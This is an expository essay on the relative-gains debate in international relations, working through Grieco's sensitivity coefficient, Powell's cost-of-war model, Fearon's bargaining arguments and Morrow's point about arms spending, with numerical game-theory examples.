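# When states care who gains more: relative gains, the cost of war and military AI

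## The dispute over relative gains, 1979 to 1990

In international relations, the relative-gains problem is the possibility that a state will reject an agreement that would leave it better off because another state would gain more. Suppose a trade agreement would make state A 25 units richer and state B 60 units richer, figures Lieshout used in *Neo-institutional realism* (1992). A shopkeeper in A's position would normally sign, but a state might refuse because B would gain more.

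The usual answer is that the shopkeeper has courts to enforce contracts and police to stop a partner who has grown rich from burning down the shop, while states have no such protection. States live in anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority above them can enforce their agreements or protect them. The term does not imply disorder, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, counted arms control and tariff truces among anarchy's outcomes, along with arms races and trade wars. But Oye noted that states under anarchy cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. If B promises never to use its new wealth against A, A cannot hold B to it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself not to exploit its later strength.

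The 25 and the 60 are absolute gains, meaning what each state gets from the agreement compared with having no agreement. The difference of 35 is B's relative gain. A has a relative-gains concern if that difference makes it reluctant to sign.

B's extra 35 units can endanger A only if two conditions hold. First, B must be able to turn the wealth into a better chance of winning a war. How far and how fast it can do so is the gain's convertibility. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* gives the plainest version of the choice, between spending on schools, parks and health care and spending on military technology. Second, B must have a reason to use what it has built. Force is usable if a state would expect to profit from it after counting the cost of war, which is everything the state expects to lose by fighting, including through retaliation, whether or not it wins. Either condition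 can hold without the other. B might find it easy to turn a trade surplus into missiles but have no use for them because any war would ruin the winner too. Or B might be ready to fight, but the gain might come too slowly to strengthen its army before A can catch up.

The offense-defense balance is how much military technology and geography favour the attacker over the defender at given force levels. Jervis (1978) used it to explain when the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave others less safe, is mild and when it is severe. Jervis argued that cooperation is easier where the defender has the advantage and where defensive forces look different from offensive ones. The balance affects who would win a war and is distinct from the cost of war, which is what the winner and the loser would each have lost by the end.

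### Waltz's question and the answer from repeated games

The argument that A should worry comes from Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) set out structural realism, the theory that anarchy and the distribution of power among states explain much of how states behave. Waltz wrote that insecure states offered a mutual gain have to ask "Who will gain more?", in a passage Grieco returned to in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). If the gain splits two to one, the state with the larger share may use its extra gain to carry out a policy meant to damage or destroy the other. This concern can arise even if neither state is aggressive by character or has such a plan today, because each is uncertain what the other will want later. Waltz covers convertibility and the use of force in a single sentence and does not explain when either condition would hold.

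Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane came to a more hopeful view of cooperation in the mid-1980s, starting from realist assumptions. Keohane's stated aim in *After Hegemony* (1984) was to show that the realists' pessimism about cooperation does not follow from those assumptions. Scholars call the resulting school neoliberal institutionalism. Its main tool was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. With the payoffs Miller gives in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a blog post last updated in 2025, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, since losing nothing beats losing 1 and losing 5 beats losing 10. So both defect and lose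 5, when each could have lost only 1 if both had cooperated. Two governments that each raise tariffs whatever the other does are in much the same position.

Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate. Miller calculates that over three rounds, each player's total penalty is 15 if both always defect and only 3 if both always cooperate. But cooperation would still fail if the players knew in advance that there were only three rounds, because nobody can punish a defection in the last one. Players who foresee this have no reason to cooperate in the second round either, and then none in the first. The argument for cooperation therefore requires a game with no known end. Axelrod ran computer tournaments of such games, which he described in 1984 in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. The most robust strategy cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's previous move.

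Against such an opponent, always cooperating is better than always defecting even for a player who gives fairly little weight to the future. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on each round relative to the one before it. With Miller's payoffs, a player who always defects loses nothing in the first round and 5 in every later round, a weighted total of 5w/(1 − w). A player who always cooperates loses 1 in every round, a weighted total of 1/(1 − w), which is the smaller loss if w is above one fifth. In this way, repeated dealings let self-interested states cooperate without a government over them. Axelrod and Keohane added in 1985 that international regimes, the standing rules and organisations through which states deal with each other, help because they tie present conduct to future dealings.

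All of this depends on the victim of a defection surviving to retaliate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who has just lost 10 starts the next round as strong as before, with the same two choices and the same payoffs. Miller points out that a prisoner's dilemma in which one side can eliminate the other is a different game. If a single defection removes the other player, the term 5w/(1 − w) vanishes, and no amount of concern for the future will deter anyone. The game also leaves out convertibility, since a player who has come out ahead in ten rounds is no better able to hurt the other in the eleventh. B could not use its extra 35 units against A, so A would have no reason to mind them.

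### Grieco's coefficient

Grieco complained in 1988 that the institutionalists had misread what realists meant by anarchy. Axelrod, Keohane and their ally Charles Lipson took it to mean that nobody enforces promises, so states may cheat. Realists had always also meant that nobody protects states from attack. Raymond Aron had written that relations between states take place "within the shadow of war". Even with a good solution to cheating, a state must still consider what an honest but much richer partner might do in ten years.

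Grieco called states "defensive positionalists" because he thought they all feared that others would pull ahead. He meant the phrase to counter a common reading of realism, in which every state wants first place for its own sake. Oran Young had described realist states as status maximizers, and Joanne Gowa had suggested that a state might value the gap between its own payoff and its partner's. Grieco accepted that some states might be like that.

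He then wrote the fear into the state's preferences. In his formula the utility of an agreement, the number by which a state ranks it against other outcomes, is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to gaps between them. Grieco likened k to a coefficient in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, which measures how strongly one state believes it must match another's weapons. He held that k is always above zero, even between allies. For state A in the trade example, a k of 0.7 gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and A just about signs. At a k of 1 the result is −10, and A refuses. The tipping point is 25/35, or roughly 0.71.

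Lieshout used this example to show that Grieco's formula is inconsistent with his prose. Grieco wrote that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit its part in an arrangement if it believes its partner is gaining more, even when its own absolute gain is large. Under the formula, the same state would accept considerable inequality. If B stood to gain 26 units instead of 60, A would refuse only if k were above 25. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored the alternative to signing. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will accept an alliance even if its ally profits far more. This objection is stronger against the prose than against the formula, because escaping destruction counts as an enormous V when measured against having no agreement.

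Even if states do care about relative gains, this preference may explain less than Grieco hoped. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that the pursuit of relative gains does impede cooperation between two states. The effect is much weaker if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma in absolute terms, and it weakens further with more than two competitors, because a state that refuses an agreement with one rival may see that rival sign with another state instead.

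The deeper problem with k is that nobody can observe it apart from the decisions it is supposed to explain. We can only infer that A's k must have been below 0.71 if it signs and above 0.71 if it refuses. A theorist who can choose k after the event can therefore fit almost any behaviour. Lieshout remarked that utilities in general are postulates and, as such, "empty of empirical content".

Grieco saw the need for a test that could go against him. Realists and institutionalists disagreed about where relative-gains concerns should appear. Among the institutionalists, Keohane expected them to impede cooperation only when states pursue goods such as status, which one state can have only if others do not, and Lipson expected them only in security relationships. Grieco therefore proposed what philosophers of science call a crucial experiment, in which each school would look for confirmation where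 conditions least favoured its own theory. Realists would study economic relations among the rich Western democracies, while institutionalists would ideally study military dealings between East and West. Grieco carried out the realist half in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), a study of the codes on non-tariff trade barriers negotiated in the Tokyo Round.

Grieco's 1988 article already pointed to some real bargains. According to the accounts he cites, plans for a European economic and monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden and West Germany was gaining too much. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, but dropped its opposition once it worried less about getting a satisfactory share of the gains alongside Sweden. Sweden helped ease that worry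 by offering most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry.

Governments clearly care about shares, but it is harder to tell from cases like these why they do. Norway would also have held out if it had cared only about its own absolute gain and expected Sweden to improve the terms, as Sweden did. Miller, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, goes further and holds that all gains are relative, because when two sides divide any good, better terms for one are worse terms for the other. This is true of how A and B split their 85 units, but not of whether they have the 85 units at all, which is the choice that matters when a state walks away from a profitable agreement.

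Norway and Sweden are also an odd pair because work by Karl Deutsch and colleagues, which Grieco himself cites, treats them as a standard example of states with real assurance that they will not fight each other. Norway's reluctance over trade is therefore unlikely to have come from fear of the Swedish army. The whole crucial experiment has the same problem. The less anyone expects war between two states, the more striking a relative-gains concern between them would be, but the less it could result from the reason Waltz gave for having one. The realist reply that intentions change and no assurance lasts for ever does not explain why Norway changed its mind, since this was as true in 1955 as in 1969. Miller similarly objects that anarchy is constant and so cannot by itself explain something that varies.

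Grieco expected k to depend on context, and he examined the influences on it in a companion article published the same year. But if k varies with a state's situation, it is more an effect of that situation than a preference, and a theory needs to explain k rather than start from it.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the dispute between the two schools to the constraints states face, whereas existing work had generally traced it to different assumptions about what states want. Miller explains the move by a comparison with economics. A monopolist and a firm in a competitive market behave differently, but no economist concludes that one cares more about profit, because both maximise profit under different conditions. Similarly, one can assume that A and B each care only about their own absolute gains, and see whether the conditions they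 face explain their behaviour.

Powell asked what circumstances would make a state behave as if it cared about relative gains. The question was new to the dispute, and an outsider can hope to observe such circumstances, unlike the value of k. His answer depended on whether the cost of war is low enough for states to use force. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, where Grieco objected that Powell's model ignored other important sources of concern about relative gains.

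## Powell's model of 1991

Powell's model is game-theoretic, meaning that each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The states' goals stay the same throughout, and whether they cooperate depends mainly on one constraint, the cost of war. If that cost is low enough for a war to be worth starting, a stronger partner may later attack a state that falls behind under an agreement, and cooperation that would have benefited both states breaks down. If the cost is so high that neither would start a war, the same two states can cooperate and ignore the gap between them.

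### Preferences and constraints

Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, applied the distinction between preferences over outcomes and preferences over actions to the dispute between the two schools. A person who always wants to stay dry may carry an umbrella on wet days and leave it at home on dry ones. Their preference over actions changes with the weather even though their preference over outcomes does not. Similarly, a state that turns down a profitable agreement has shown which action it prefers, but it may want exactly the same outcomes as a state that signs.

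Powell suspected that the prisoner's dilemma had made it easier for theorists to confuse what a state wants with what it does. In a single round of that game, defecting is always a player's best move, whatever the other does, so anyone who knows what a player wants also knows what it will do. The distinction matters when a player's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

But Powell also warned against pushing the distinction too hard, because an outcome in one game may be a policy choice in a larger one. For example, a trade agreement is the outcome of trade talks, but signing it is only an early move in a longer game that may end in war. Someone who studies only the talks and sees a state refuse a profitable agreement will probably conclude that the state dislikes being behind, while someone who studies the longer game may find that it is worried about the possible war.

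Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, made a similar complaint about the institutionalists' methods. Scholars would ask which game, with two players and two choices each, best fitted a given case. They were in effect asking what the states' preferences were, and the theory did not help them answer. Most of the explanation therefore came from arguments over which preferences to assume, before any analysis of the game. Miller pointed out in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that evidence cannot settle such arguments. Evidence can at least bear on how much a war would cost, or how quickly a country could turn wealth into weapons.

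### A worked example

The following example illustrates the logic with numbers that are not Powell's. States A and B each want to get as many units as possible over two stages, and neither cares how many the other gets.

In the first stage, states A and B can sign a deal that gives A 6 and B 4. Without a deal, each gets 3. The absolute gain from the deal is therefore 3 for A and 1 for B, so A's relative gain is 2.

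In the second stage there is a prize worth 10, which could be a disputed province. The two states split it equally unless one of them attacks. If there is a war, the winner takes the whole prize and each side pays a cost c, win or lose. A's chance of winning is

0.5 + m × (A's gain − B's gain)

where m is convertibility. It is a different kind of quantity from Grieco's k, which measured how much a state minds a gap, because m measures what the gap does to the odds in a war. Suppose that m is 0.1, so that each unit of relative gain adds ten percentage points to A's chance of winning. Fearon, in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, used a similar link for territory, with land gained today changing the military odds tomorrow.

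B's best choice in the first stage depends on what would happen in the second. If the two have signed, A has a 0.7 chance of winning a war. It can expect 7 units of the prize from fighting, less the cost c, and gets 5 from peace, so it attacks if c is below 2. B, with a 0.3 chance, has no reason to attack. If the two have not signed, each has an even chance of winning. War would then give each of them 5 − c, while peace gives each 5, so neither attacks.

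Now let c be 1. If B signs, it gets 4 from the deal. A then attacks, and B can expect 3 units of the prize but loses 1 by fighting, for a total of 6. If B refuses, it gets 3 in the first stage and 5 in the second, for a total of 8. B therefore refuses, giving up an absolute gain because its partner would have gained more, as the realists said states do.

If c is 3 instead, attacking would bring A only 4, so A takes its 5 without fighting. B gets 4 from the deal and 5 from the prize, for a total of 9, more than the 8 it would get by refusing. B therefore signs, even though A still gains 2 more than B does and would still win a war seven times out of ten.

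Lower convertibility can also make the deal possible. If m is 0.02, the deal raises A's chance of winning only to 0.54, and A attacks only if c is below 0.4. At a cost of 1, which was low enough to stop the deal before, A now does not attack, so B signs.

| Convertibility (m) | Cost of war (c) | A's chance of winning after the deal | What A expects from attacking (peace brings 5) | B's total if it signs (refusing brings 8) | B's choice |
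|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 | 6 | 6 | refuses |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.70 | 4 | 9 | signs |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.54 | 4.4 | 9 | signs |
| 0.02 | 3 | 0.54 | 2.4 | 9 | signs |

B's preferences are the same in every row. It refuses to sign only when both the gain is easy to convert and war would do little damage.

No war takes place in any of the four rows. B refuses the deal whenever A would have attacked, and without the deal A has no advantage to exploit. An observer would see two states at peace and a failed trade negotiation. The mechanism is therefore hard to detect from outside, because there would be no war whether or not B was right to worry.

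### How cheap is cheap?

In general, A attacks if

m × A's relative gain × the size of the prize > c

With the original numbers the left-hand side is 0.1 × 2 × 10, which gives the threshold of 2.

The size of the prize matters as much as the other two terms. Suppose the prize is worth 30, with m at 0.1 and c at 3. A now expects 21 − 3, or 18, from a war and 15 from peace, so it attacks. B would get 10 if it signed and 18 if it refused. A cost of 3 kept the peace when the prize was 10, but it is too small when the prize is 30. Calling a war costly therefore means little unless we also say what the two sides would be fighting over. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) is loose in the same way when it says that war between rational actors requires costs that are not overwhelmingly high.

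The threshold marks the point at which A would attack, but B might still accept the deal there, because it weighs what it would lose in the attack against what it gains from the deal. If m is 0.02 and the cost of war, c, is only 0.3, A attacks, since it expects 5.1 from war and 5 from peace. B still expects 4.6 units of the prize, so its total from signing is 4 + 4.6 − 0.3, or 8.3. Since that is more than 8, B signs a deal that it knows will lead to a war.

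When m is 0.02, B never refuses the deal, however low the cost of war. A attacks only if c is below 0.4, and B then loses less than 0.8 from the attack, while the deal brings it an extra 1. It is hard to think of a real war with costs this low, but the case shows that usable force is not enough to produce a relative-gains concern. The gain must also shift the odds so far that the state left behind would lose more in the war than it gained from the agreement.

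So far B has known exactly what a war would cost, whereas Waltz's insecure state did not know what its partner would want later. Suppose that B has to decide before it knows whether war will cost 1 or 3, with m back at 0.1 and the prize at 10. Signing brings B 6 if war is cheap and 9 if it is expensive, while refusing brings 8 either way. B refuses if it thinks the chance of a cheap war is above one third. At a chance of 40 percent, signing is worth 7.8 on average, so B turns down a profitable deal even though it believes that A would probably have left it in peace.

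### Why A cannot simply promise

When war costs 1, B's refusal leaves both states worse off than if B had signed and the two had then kept the peace. Each gets 8, when A could have had 11 and B 9. A would gladly promise not to attack in return for B's signature, and it might mean it. But once A has its 6 units from the deal, attacking is worth 6 more and peace only 5. B can foresee this, so it doesn't sign.

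A commitment problem, as Powell (2006) described it, involves both an incentive to break an agreement and an inability to commit to it. Raising the cost of war from 1 to 3 removes A's incentive to break its promise, but A is no better able to bind itself than before. This answers the objection that anarchy is constant and so cannot explain something that varies. Because of anarchy, A's promises are worth nothing on their own, but the cost of war determines whether B needs a promise at all.

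A court would solve the problem. A could sign a contract to pay B a fine of 2 units if it attacked. Attacking would then bring A 4 instead of 6, so A would keep the peace, B would sign the deal, and A would never have to pay the fine. A would therefore be better off for agreeing to the fine. Without a court, B would have to collect the fine itself, from a state that had become stronger than B.

Institutionalists usually rely on retaliation to enforce agreements that no court can. According to Fearon, relative-gains problems belong to the same family as the prisoner's dilemmas that institutionalists study, but copying the other player's last move may not solve them. An agreement changes the states' future bargaining power, so a state may no longer be able to retaliate effectively when it needs to. Retaliation can sustain other bargains, such as Fearon's example of an understanding about spy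 satellites. Each side knows that if it shoots down the other's satellites it will lose its own, because a country that has lost a satellite can still shoot one down.

Civil wars are closer to B's position. A peace settlement may require the warring factions to share power. But the faction that gains control of the state may need to break its word only once to eliminate the others or permanently weaken them. Fearon noted that the threat of retaliation then does little to enforce the settlement, even though the factions will live in the same country for decades and care a great deal about the future.

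The failure does not depend on ignorance or misjudgment, since in the basic example both states know all the numbers and A knows why B refuses. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, later gave a general condition for such failures. Large, rapid changes in the two sides' relative power lead to inefficient results, which leave both worse off than they could have been, even if everyone is fully informed. In the example, A's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 in one step, before the two states get to the prize, whereas a slower shift would give B time to respond.

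### Could the two states divide the gains differently?

B has turned down one particular split, but the two could share the deal's 10 units in other ways. With m at 0.1 and c at 1, A attacks only if its relative gain is more than 1. Suppose A takes 5.4 and B takes 4.6. A's chance of winning is then 0.58, and a war would bring it 4.8, less than the 5 it gets from peace, so it doesn't attack. A's total is 10.4 and B's is 9.6, so both are better off than without a deal.

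Fearon argued that states face a relative-gains problem only if they are unable to commit and also unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power. He complained that those who stress relative gains had not explained when such a division would be impossible. Snidal had already raised the point in 1991, and Grieco had replied that states sometimes do receive unequal gains and that it was implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the difficulty away. That is surely true, but it doesn't explain when bargaining will fail.

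Perhaps the two states cannot agree on how to share. When war costs 1, any split that gives A between 4.5 and 5.5 units is safe. A wants 5.5 and B wants A to get 4.5, and each may hold out in the hope that the other gives way. Fearon called this the bargaining problem. If it is what keeps states from finding a safe split, then relative gains can block a deal only when there is also a bargaining problem. Fearon also argued that concern for the future, which the institutionalists had counted on to make cooperation easier, can make bargaining harder, because a slightly better share is worth a long wait if the deal will last for decades.

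States that care only about their own absolute gains also haggle over shares, so it is easy to mistake a bargaining problem for a relative-gains concern. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if A destroyed part of its gain instead of giving it to B. If A destroyed 1.2 of its 6 units, it would have 4.8 to B's 4. Its relative gain would fall to 0.8, and it would no longer have a reason to attack. B would then sign and end up with 9, even though it had received nothing extra from A. A state that was only holding out for better terms would gain nothing from A's loss. Swedish money helped to persuade Norway, and nothing suggests that making Sweden poorer without paying Norway would have had the same effect.

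Fearon's other possible explanation combines uncertainty with caution. Suppose a deal will give one state 7 units and the other 3, and when they sign, each is equally likely to get the larger share. With m at 0.1 and c at 1, the state that gets 7 will have a 0.9 chance of winning a war, and it will attack. Its total will be 15 and the other state's will be 3. The average is 9, more than the 8 that each could have without a deal, so a state that cared only about averages would sign. A more cautious state might well prefer a certain 8 to an even chance of ending up with 3. The expected shares are already equal, so the states have nothing to redivide when they sign. Fearon offered this only as a possibility in principle and noted that the literature on relative gains had not developed it. It seems most likely to matter for agreements about new technology, where nobody can say in advance which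 side will make better use of it.

### Grieco's coefficient again

Under Grieco's formula, signing is worth 4 − 2k to B and refusing is worth 3. B refuses when war costs 1, which would imply a k above 0.5, but signs when war costs 3, which would imply a k below 0.5, as if B had come to care less about the gap.

The example gives k a value that does not have to be guessed from B's decisions. When A would attack, B's total over the two stages is

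B's payoff from the deal − (m × 10) × A's relative gain + (5 − c)

When m is 0.1, the number in the first pair of brackets is 1, and it corresponds exactly to Grieco's k. When A would not attack, B's total is its payoff from the deal plus 5, so k is zero. So k equals convertibility multiplied by the size of the prize if force is usable, and zero otherwise. An outsider could try to estimate each of these from army budgets, technology and the value of the disputed prize.

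In economics, a reduced form is a formula that summarises the result of a longer process without describing the process. Powell suggested in 1994 that Grieco's formula could be read as a reduced form, though he doubted that Grieco read it that way. Grieco seemed to claim that a state's utility must always include a term for relative gains. Powell thought this could be true of a particular model but not of all models.

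The two readings lead to different predictions. If k is a preference, it will presumably stay roughly the same when the cost of war changes. If it is a reduced form, a value estimated from two rivals' behavior when the cost of war was low will be wrong once the cost is high, possibly by a lot. In the example, k drops from 1 to zero as the cost passes 2. In a more realistic version, k would probably fall more gradually, because governments are unsure what a war would cost and would give some weight to both a low and a high cost. That would be closer to Grieco's view that k is always above zero.

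### The two schools as special cases

Powell concluded that many of the differences between structural realism and neoliberal institutionalism appear as special cases of his model. States behave much as Waltz and Grieco said they would when the cost of war is low enough for force to be usable, and more as Keohane and Axelrod expected when the cost is too high. Both schools can therefore be right about different pairs of states, or about the same pair in different decades.

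The claim covers many of the differences, but not all. The worked example leaves out cheating, for example, because its two states either carry out the deal or never sign it. Even two states with no reason to fear a war may fail to cooperate because each expects the other to break the agreement, and the institutionalists' work on monitoring and reputation still applies to such cases.

Powell's approach also implies that whether an agreement deals with trade or security is a poor guide to whether it will raise relative-gains concerns. A deal on machine tools could worry a state if its partner could quickly turn the machines into weapons and might gain by using them. An arms agreement between two states that could never gain by fighting need not worry either.

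Norway's reluctance to trade with Sweden still poses a problem for Powell's account, because fear of war is unlikely to explain it. If Norway was only holding out for better terms, the case doesn't count against his model. But if Norway objected to the difference in gains itself, the model doesn't explain why.

The worked example also allows A only to attack or do nothing, although a stronger state might get a larger share of the prize without a fight by demanding it. B cannot respond to A's gain by spending more on its own army, a choice Powell gave states in a model he published in 1993. The example also assumes that striking first brings no advantage.

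## Objections and the addition of arms spending, 1993 to 1997

In the exchange that Grieco and colleagues published in 1993, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but incomplete, because the danger of war is not the only reason to mind a partner's larger gain. If he was right, the model understates the problem. Two other objections suggest that it overstates the problem, because real governments also bargain over threats and buy weapons, and a state that can do either has less reason to reject a deal that favours its partner.

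### Grieco's other reasons for concern

In his 1988 article, Grieco had expected k, his coefficient of sensitivity to gaps, to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the agreement concerns security, and when the state's own power has been declining. He also expected it to be higher when the partner can easily turn its gains into capabilities in the same field or influence in other fields.

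Powell's framework can explain most of this list without assuming any change in what states want. Old enemies usually have more to fight over, which in the worked example means a larger prize. An agreement about weapons will probably shift the military odds more than one about wheat, so its convertibility is higher. Decline matters because it brings a state closer to the point at which its partner would attack. Suppose that war costs each side 1.5 and that a deal would give A 5.5 units and B 4.5, a relative gain of 1 for A. If the two start with equal chances of winning a war, the deal raises A's chance to 0.6. A still does better by keeping the peace, so B signs. If B's chance has fallen to 0.4 before the talks, the same deal raises A's chance to 0.7 and A would attack, so B refuses terms it would have accepted before its decline.

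Influence in other fields is harder to fit into Powell's argument. A country that has grown rich under one trade agreement can more easily walk away from the next round of talks, so its partner may have to accept worse terms. A partner that foresees this could worry about relative gains even if war were unthinkable. Norway's attitude to Sweden might be an example, though the case does not prove it. Powell's conclusion that a high cost of war removes the concern therefore holds only for concern that comes from the danger of force.

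Powell answered in 1993 by returning to his distinction between preferences and constraints. In his 1994 review of the debate, as Miller summarises it, he objected that theorists had treated concern about relative gains as a cause when it is an effect of how secure states are. Grieco's list tends to support Powell here, because every item on it describes a state's situation. Grieco was probably right that Powell had left some situations out, but the remedy is to model them too.

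Grieco criticized Snidal more harshly, saying that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realists' arguments. Snidal replied with another proof of his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. The new proof did not rely on the assumptions Grieco had attacked.

### Buying off an attack

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that the central puzzle about war is why states fight instead of settling. War is costly and risky, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Historians often explain a war by showing that leaders expected to gain more from it than it would cost them, but on Fearon's argument they must also explain why the states did not settle.

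The worked example has the same gap. After the deal, A has a 0.7 chance of winning the prize of 10 units. If war costs each side 1 unit, A expects 6 from attacking and B expects only 2, so fighting would lose them 2 units in total. B could instead offer A 6 units of the prize and keep 4, which would leave A as well off as if it attacked and give B twice what it expects from war.

In general, if A accepts an offer that leaves it no worse off than fighting, B has to concede 7 − c, which is what A expects from war. B keeps 3 + c of the prize and gets 4 from the deal, for a total of 7 + c. If it refuses the deal, it still gets 8. B therefore refuses only if c is below 1, whereas without bargaining it refused whenever c was below 2.

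| Cost of war (c) | B's total if it signs and cannot buy A off | A's share of the prize if B can buy it off | B's total if it signs and can buy A off | B's choice (refusing brings 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | refuses either way |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | signs only if it can buy A off |
| 2.5 | 9 | 5 | 9 | signs either way |

In the middle row, B signs the deal although it knows that A will make a demand afterwards. Meeting the demand will take half a unit from B's share of the prize, but the deal gives B a whole extra unit. In the top row, B would lose more to the demand than it gained from the deal, so it turns the deal down. It does this even though it doesn't expect a war, because it would give in before one began.

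States can therefore still care about relative gains because they fear later demands. Fearon wrote in 1998 of states using their relative gains "to extort or extract further gains in the future". In the example, such a demand works only if force is usable, even though nobody uses it. When c is above 2, A can ask for more than half of the prize, but B can ignore the request because A would be worse off if it carried out its threat.

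The threshold of 1 also assumes, generously, that B negotiates well enough to keep all of the 2c that the two states save by not fighting. If A could name its terms instead, it would demand 7 + c and leave B with 3 − c, which is what B expects from a war. B would then refuse the deal whenever c was below 2, just as it would if bargaining were impossible. Even if B kept three quarters of the saving, its total from signing would be 7 + c/2, which does not reach 8 until c reaches 2. So in this example bargaining changes B's decision only if B keeps more than three quarters of the saving, which seems unlikely for a state that has just fallen behind.

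A's advantage may also last beyond a single dispute. Suppose that the two states will divide ten such prizes in turn, each according to the odds that the deal produced. B loses 2 − c in concessions on each prize, while the deal gave it one extra unit only once. B now refuses the deal if c is below 1.9. If the deal instead gives B an extra unit before every dispute, and the odds shift no further, the threshold stays at 1. Bargaining can thus prevent the war but leave most of the concern about relative gains, depending on how the benefits of the deal are spread over time.

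Some evidence suggests that governments do see military strength as a source of concessions. In a June 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy could not go on matching American military output indefinitely. He called the United States' greater military potential "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads the memo as a case for holding out. Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive, but he expected the Soviets to back down first and thought the eventual terms would justify waiting. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had read the arms control talks of the 1950s differently, concluding that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could have reached with Moscow. If Fearon is right, Dulles was thinking much as A does in the example, and a Soviet official would have had good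 reason to worry about American demands.

### Guns and butter

Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, let states respond to danger by arming. In his model, two states repeatedly decide, with no fixed end, how to divide their resources and whether to attack. They can spend on things they value for their own sake ("butter") or on military power ("guns"), which is useful only for protecting their own butter or seizing the other state's.

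Arms deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed, but they also make peace worth less, because a state can't consume what it spends on them. Suppose, with numbers that are again not Powell's, that two equal states each have an income of 10 a year and spend g of it on arms. Peace is then worth 10 − g a year to each. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning. The winner takes both incomes, less 6 a year for lasting damage, and no longer needs to spend anything on arms. The loser gets nothing. War is therefore worth 7 a year on average to each state, so both prefer peace only if g is below 3. If deterring an attack takes 4 a year, peace is worth only 6, and both prefer war.

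In the worked example, a state compared the spoils of victory with the damage of fighting. Once arms spending is included, the cost of war also depends on how much money the state would save by no longer having an enemy. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) makes the same point about kings, who will be more willing to risk war in a crisis if deterring their rivals is expensive. It also describes a democracy whose citizens have no wish to exploit the people of a neighbouring dictatorship. The dictator may still want the democracy's land, so the democracy has to pay for an army, and it may then want to attack the dictatorship just to end that expense.

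Powell nevertheless found that peace is possible. He gave sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in which neither state ever attacks. In an equilibrium, neither state can gain by changing its strategy alone. One peaceful outcome is better for both states than any other peaceful outcome. The states can reach it by following a rule that depends only on their present circumstances, so they do not need the long memories and threats of punishment that the institutionalists relied on.

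He also concluded that the problem of absolute and relative gains is "superfluous". In the model, each state wants only butter for itself, and it watches the other's guns because they affect how much butter it will keep. The model therefore needs no separate term for relative gains, though a government in it would still have every reason to care about its rival's income. Powell also thought that anarchy had little significance peculiar to international politics. Two factions in a civil war, for example, would face much the same choice between guns and butter.

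Trade can strengthen the case for peace. *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* adds it to a similar choice between fighting once and staying armed while negotiating repeatedly. The winner of a war no longer has to arm, but war also rules out trade between the two states. In the numerical example, if trade adds 1 a year to each state's income during peace, peace is worth 11 − g, and war looks better only if the arms burden exceeds 4. However, this calculation gives both states the same gain, while the dispute over relative gains was about deals with unequal gains.

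### Morrow's argument

In *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, James Morrow (1997) pointed out that a state whose trading partner gains more can use its own gains from the agreement to arm, whereas realists had described it watching helplessly as its partner grew stronger. If the state can meet the new threat without spending its whole gain on the military, it is better off with the agreement than without it.

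The worked example gives A an absolute gain of 3 and B an absolute gain of 1. If A spends a fifth of its gain (0.6 units) on arms, B can match this out of its own gain and keep 0.4, leaving the military balance where it was before the deal. If A spends half of its gain, B needs 1.5 units to match it and ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had refused. B can match all of A's extra arms and still profit as long as A spends less than a third of its gain on them.

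For other deals, the limit is B's gain divided by A's. If A gained ten times as much as B, B could match A's arms spending out of its own gain unless A spent more than a tenth of its gain on arms. Most governments at peace spend only a few percent of national income on defence. If A spent 4 percent of its gain on arms, B could afford to match it unless A had gained more than twenty-five times as much. Morrow therefore concluded that the division of benefits must be very unequal to cause trouble, unless states spend a large fraction of their gains on the military. Game Theory 101 similarly limits the problem to extremely disadvantageous trade agreements.

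Morrow also said that concern about relative gains should not block trade, even between rivals. That conclusion relies heavily on states spending only a small fraction of extra income on arms. A peacetime average may be a poor guide to how a hostile government would spend it, especially if that government was already planning a war. B might reasonably fear that A would spend well over 4 percent of its next unit of income on arms.

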